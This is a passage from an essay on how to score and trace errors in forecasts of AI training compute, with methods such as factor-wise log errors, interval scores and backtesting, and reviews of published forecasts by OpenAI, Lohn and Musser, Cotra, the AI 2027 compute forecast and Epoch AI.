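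The cruxes still had some practical value. When Dai and colleagues gave other models the answers to Opus's sub-questions, those models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. The newest models may well do better than the eight in the test, since scores correlated strongly with general capability (0.90).

Small differences in a question's wording had large effects on its score. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Opus's question was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market, and Opus's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had adjusted, so DeepSeek's question scored only 0.002 bits.

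The same applies to sub-questions about training compute. The question "Will a developer charge customers for a model trained with more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP?" might resolve months after outsiders have worked out the size of the run from its chips and power use. A question about when a single run first uses most of a known data center would probably resolve earlier, while a builder still had time to act on the answer.

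## Scoring the forecast and tracing its errors

Early in 2030, someone can divide the size of the largest known training run by the baseline and compare the result with the forecast. That comparison alone isn't very informative, because a forecast can be close for bad reasons. The forecaster learns more by also scoring every factor.

### Splitting the error by factor

When factors multiply, the total error on a log scale is the sum of the factor errors:

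log(forecast ÷ outcome) = sum of log(forecast factor ÷ actual factor)

A positive error means the forecast was too high. Suppose the record grows 30-fold, almost exactly as the inside view predicted.

| Factor | Forecast | Made-up outcome | Error (base-10 log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World computing stock | 15 | 25 | −0.22 |
| Leading company's share | 1.7 | 1.2 | +0.15 |
| Portion of its chips in one run | 1 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
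| Training time | 1.2 | 2 | −0.22 |
| Product | 31 | 30 | +0.01 |

Every factor was wrong by at least 40%, and the total was right only because the errors canceled. If they had all been in the same direction, the forecast would have missed by a factor of almost eight. A forecaster who checked only the total would use the same four estimates next time, when the errors might not cancel.

To trace errors this way, the forecaster has to write down each factor's median and range now, along with the source that will be used to check it. Some factors, such as the portion of chips used in one run, will have no public data. The forecaster can infer that portion by subtracting the other factors' errors from the total error, but the result will include any mistakes in measuring the other factors.

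If the formula isn't a simple product, each input's share of the error depends on the order in which the forecaster corrects the inputs. Suppose chip output depends on the scarcer of packaging and memory, and both grew 10-fold instead of the expected 15-fold. Correcting either input removes the whole error, so whichever is corrected first gets all the blame, even though both shortfalls matter. Averaging over both orders gives each input half the blame. This average is called the Shapley value.

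### Scoring a range

The simplest test of a set of 80% ranges is coverage, the share that contain the outcome. Measuring it takes many forecasts, because with only ten, a perfectly calibrated forecaster still has a 12% chance of six or fewer hits. A forecaster can also game coverage by giving eight absurdly wide ranges and two very narrow ones, which would score exactly 80%.

The interval score fixes this by charging for width. For an 80% range on a log scale,

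score = width + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

Lower scores are better. Multiplying the penalty by 10 gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the 80% range they actually believe. Raising the top of the range by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty by ten times as much if the outcome is above the top. The added width equals the expected reduction in penalty when the chance of an outcome above the top is exactly 10%, which is where the top of an 80% range belongs.

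The two ways of combining views on the running question show the trade-off. The mixture gave a range of 6 to 270, while precision weighting gave a narrower range of 10 to 140.

| Outcome | Score for 6 to 270 | Score for 10 to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 1.65 | 1.15 |
| 250-fold | 1.65 | 3.66 |

The narrow range scores better if the outcome is near the middle and much worse if it isn't. The interval score ignores the median, so a forecaster who has a full distribution can use the continuous ranked probability score instead. This score takes the squared error for the chance of exceeding a threshold, as in the Brier score, and adds it up over every possible threshold.

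### Backtesting

A forecaster who doesn't want to wait until 2030 can backtest by choosing a past date, hiding all later data, running the same procedure, and scoring the result. Epoch AI did this for its forecast of the number of large models. Using data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would exceed each of four compute thresholds in 2024. Its predictions were off by 5 models on average, and by 8.5 when it used data only up to 2019.

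That backtest covers only part of the method, because Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute instead of calculating compute from investment, chip prices and training time. Kumar and Manning also checked their model against data from 2020–2023, but those years overlap with the data they used to build it.

Later knowledge can also leak into a backtest through the data. The number of notable models in Epoch AI's database appears to fall after 2021, and in a copy from a year earlier, the fall began even sooner. Epoch AI thinks delays in recording models explain much of this. A fair backtest would use the database as it stood on the chosen date. For the compute record, testing overlapping three-year windows would add little to the two separate windows.

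### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

Published forecasts are a harder test because nobody could adjust them afterwards. Most of the outcomes below are estimates of undisclosed training runs, so an apparent miss of less than about a factor of two may be an error in the estimate of the outcome.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year. It argued that the trend could last several more years and that nobody should be confident it would stop soon, but it made no numerical forecast.

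Simply extending the trend line gave a badly wrong forecast. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 forum post by Lyzhov, reports that the compute used in the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. The line was therefore at least 500 times too high after three years. By September 2026 it would have reached about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 9,000 times the estimate for Astra, which is too large a gap to be explained by any plausible error in that estimate.

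Errors in OpenAI's data don't explain the miss either. OpenAI aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of two or three. Even if it had overestimated the last models by a factor of three, compute would still have grown about 9-fold a year over those five years. The last points on the chart, DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, may also have made the slope too steep, because DeepMind used far more compute on them than was usual at the time.

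Spending was the factor that fell short. OpenAI attributed most of the growth in compute to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and it put the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 at single-digit millions of dollars. With compute per dollar improving about 1.4-fold a year, spending would have had to grow about 8-fold a year for compute to stay on the trend line. If Astra's 100,000 chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, the hardware for the largest run costs roughly a thousand times as much as it did in 2018, an increase of about 2.3-fold a year.

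### Lohn and Musser's slowdown

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) predicted that OpenAI's trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. Lohn and Musser calculated that by June 2026, training a model on the trend line would cost more than the annual output of the United States. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would be delayed only until May 2027.

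They were right about the trend, which had already failed by 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with less than a fifth of the compute it implied. They also expected AI progress to depend less on larger training runs, but the compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. They thought coordinating many processors was arguably the main obstacle. Their largest example of a training run used 4,480 chips, while Astra's used more than 100,000.

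Their estimate of chip supply is a real case of errors that canceled. They assumed that data centers would receive 35 million AI chips a year, and that each chip would last three years and perform 163 trillion operations per second in practice. Epoch AI later estimated 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, each performing about 400 trillion operations per second at 40% utilization.

Lohn and Musser: 105 million × (1.63 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s

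Later estimate: 20 million × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

The estimated number of chips was about five times too high and the estimated speed about 2.5 times too low, so the total was only about twice too high. Lohn and Musser had warned that their chip count was probably an overestimate. They also showed that even a tenfold error in the count would make only a year's difference to when one model would need every chip.

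They also estimated the cost of GPT-4 more than a year before it came out. Assuming it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, they calculated that training would take a minimum of about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. OpenAI has not published the true figures, but the usual estimates today are 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about $100 million. Both of their figures were roughly twice as high as these, so their cost per operation was almost right.

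### Cotra's spending and price inputs

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025, and that such spending would then double every two years. It also assumed that compute per dollar would double every 2.5 years.

The figure for 2025 looks about right. Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting H100s at 40% utilization and a made-up $3 an hour, that comes to

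(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) × $3 ≈ $1.0 billion

This was a bold forecast for its time. Lohn and Musser cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, so training costs had to grow 2.9-fold a year to reach $1 billion five years later.

The growth rates after 2025 look too low. The table compares Cotra's yearly multiples with Epoch AI's recent trends.

| Input | Cotra, after 2025 | Recent trend | Gap (base-10 log) |
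|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.41 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.32 | 1.49 | 0.05 |
| Product | 1.87 | 5.2 | 0.45 |

Spending accounts for almost 90% of the gap. The verdict is provisional because only a year has passed since 2025, and because Epoch AI's cost trend mostly covers earlier years, when Cotra also expected fast growth.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an analysis by Crox that found that Cotra underestimated the growth of "effective compute". That measure also counts improvements in algorithms, which the running question leaves out, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the whole shortfall as an error about spending or chips.

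### The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*

Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years, projected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026, and 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027. The largest known run in February 2026 was still Grok 4, so the forecast for that date was too high by a factor of eight, or 0.90 on a base-10 log scale. It was four times Astra's total.

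Dean's figures for money and chips held up well. Dean expected the leading company to spend $16 billion on compute in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, which was therefore about $17 billion. The errors are about −0.05 for the world's computing stock and +0.02 for the leading company's share of it. That leaves 0.92 for how the company used its chips. Utilization can't explain it, because Dean's 30% was already at the low end of the usual range. If the largest runs lasted about 100 days instead of the eight months Dean assumed, training time explains about 0.4. Most of the rest comes from the portion of chips used in one run.

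Dean had acknowledged this in advance, labeling the forecast's sections on chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed" and describing the section on how companies use their chips as a best guess. That last description was accurate, but the forecast gave a single number for each run, with no range to show how much the guess could change the result.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, reached a similar verdict. It found compute growth mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that nobody had yet used more compute on a single run than OpenAI did on GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though it stressed the uncertainty. Epoch AI instead gives the record for that period to Grok 4. Since two groups that follow the subject closely disagree about which model held the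 record, the running question may also be hard to score in 2030.

### Two forecasts of model counts

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. In April 2025, when there were two models above that threshold, Kumar and Manning forecast that there would be 45 to 148 by the end of 2028.

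Neither forecast can be scored yet. Epoch AI's deadline is a few weeks away, but nobody has published a count for late 2026 that follows its rules. Epoch AI counts separate training runs, so several products built on one base model count once. The AI Futures Project thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably share a base model, in which case the three releases would add only one to the count.

Some inputs already look too high. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, three times Astra's size. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below 10²⁶ FLOP also points to a lower count.

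Kumar and Manning's forecast has a less visible weakness. They took the share of AI compute that goes to training released models from Dean's analysis, which was weakest on how companies use their chips. Because both forecasts rely on this doubtful input, their agreement is less reassuring than it might seem.

The two forecasts will also be scored differently. Kumar and Manning gave a 90% interval, which can be scored with the interval score if the penalty is 20 instead of 10. Epoch AI attached no probabilities to its three scenarios, so a count of 15, though between 10 and 80, wouldn't show whether Epoch AI was well calibrated.

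### Bias, information and noise

Splitting an error by factor shows where a forecast went wrong. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits it by the kind of mistake the forecaster made. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Lack of information means missing evidence that would have helped. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

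They explain the difference by asking for the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The Brier scores in this table are calculated from their example.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | always 25% | 0.188 |
| Learns the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance | always 36% | 0.200 |
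| Learns an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The second and fourth forecasters give the same mix of answers. One forecast isn't enough to tell them apart, but over many rounds only the second forecaster's answers track the results.

For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine a hidden quantity, *Z*, that sums up all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that doesn't exist yet. The event happens if *Z* is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, *R*. The three parts are then

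bias = mean of *R* − mean of *Z*

information = covariance of *R* and *Z*

noise = variance of *R* − covariance of *R* and *Z*

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. They fitted this model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. Each comparison used between 87 and 191 questions. The last three columns give the estimated reduction in the first group's Brier score from each source.

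| Comparison | Brier scores | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21, 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams and teams of superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

Noise reduction was the largest source of improvement every time. The result for training is surprising because its designers meant it to reduce biases such as ignoring base rates, but it seems to have worked by making people more consistent. Satopää and colleagues also estimated that removing all noise would cut the Brier score by about 50%. Removing all bias would cut it by about 25%, as would supplying all the missing information.

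The model counts anything it can't otherwise explain as noise, so its noise estimate could include systematic effects that it leaves out. When Satopää and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, it recovered the true values fairly well, but they couldn't completely rule out this error.

The researchers also found that about ten days before questions closed, superforecasters, the best forecasters, became more biased than ordinary teams because they pushed their forecasts for unlikely events too close to 0%. The researchers suspect that they were trying to win. A proper score rewards honesty only when people care more about their score than their rank. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will usually score slightly better, and the expected loss is only 0.002.

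### Where to spend the effort

A forecaster can easily reduce noise by estimating each factor, estimating it again a week later without looking at the first answer, and averaging the two on a log scale. If the noise in the two attempts is independent, this halves its variance. Asking other people helps more, since they are less likely to repeat the same mistake. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets also reduce bias and draw out more information.

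Noise probably doesn't account for half the error on the running question. The 2021 results cover yes-or-no questions at most 60 days from closing, when much of the relevant evidence was already in the news. Noise should also push some forecasts too high and others too low. Dean's and Nesov's errors were in the same direction and came from the same assumption about how much computing power a developer would put into one run, so averaging their forecasts would still give an answer four times Astra's size.

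Two forecasts can't establish whether that was bias or missing information. Both forecasters made the same assumption, so their forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than two, which is weak grounds for dividing the next capacity-based forecast by four. The inside view in this case already starts from Astra's actual size, so dividing it by four would correct the same mistake twice. After an hour or two of repeat estimates, it is more useful to look for evidence of how companies divide their chips, and to record a separate forecast of that share so that its error can be seen in 2030.
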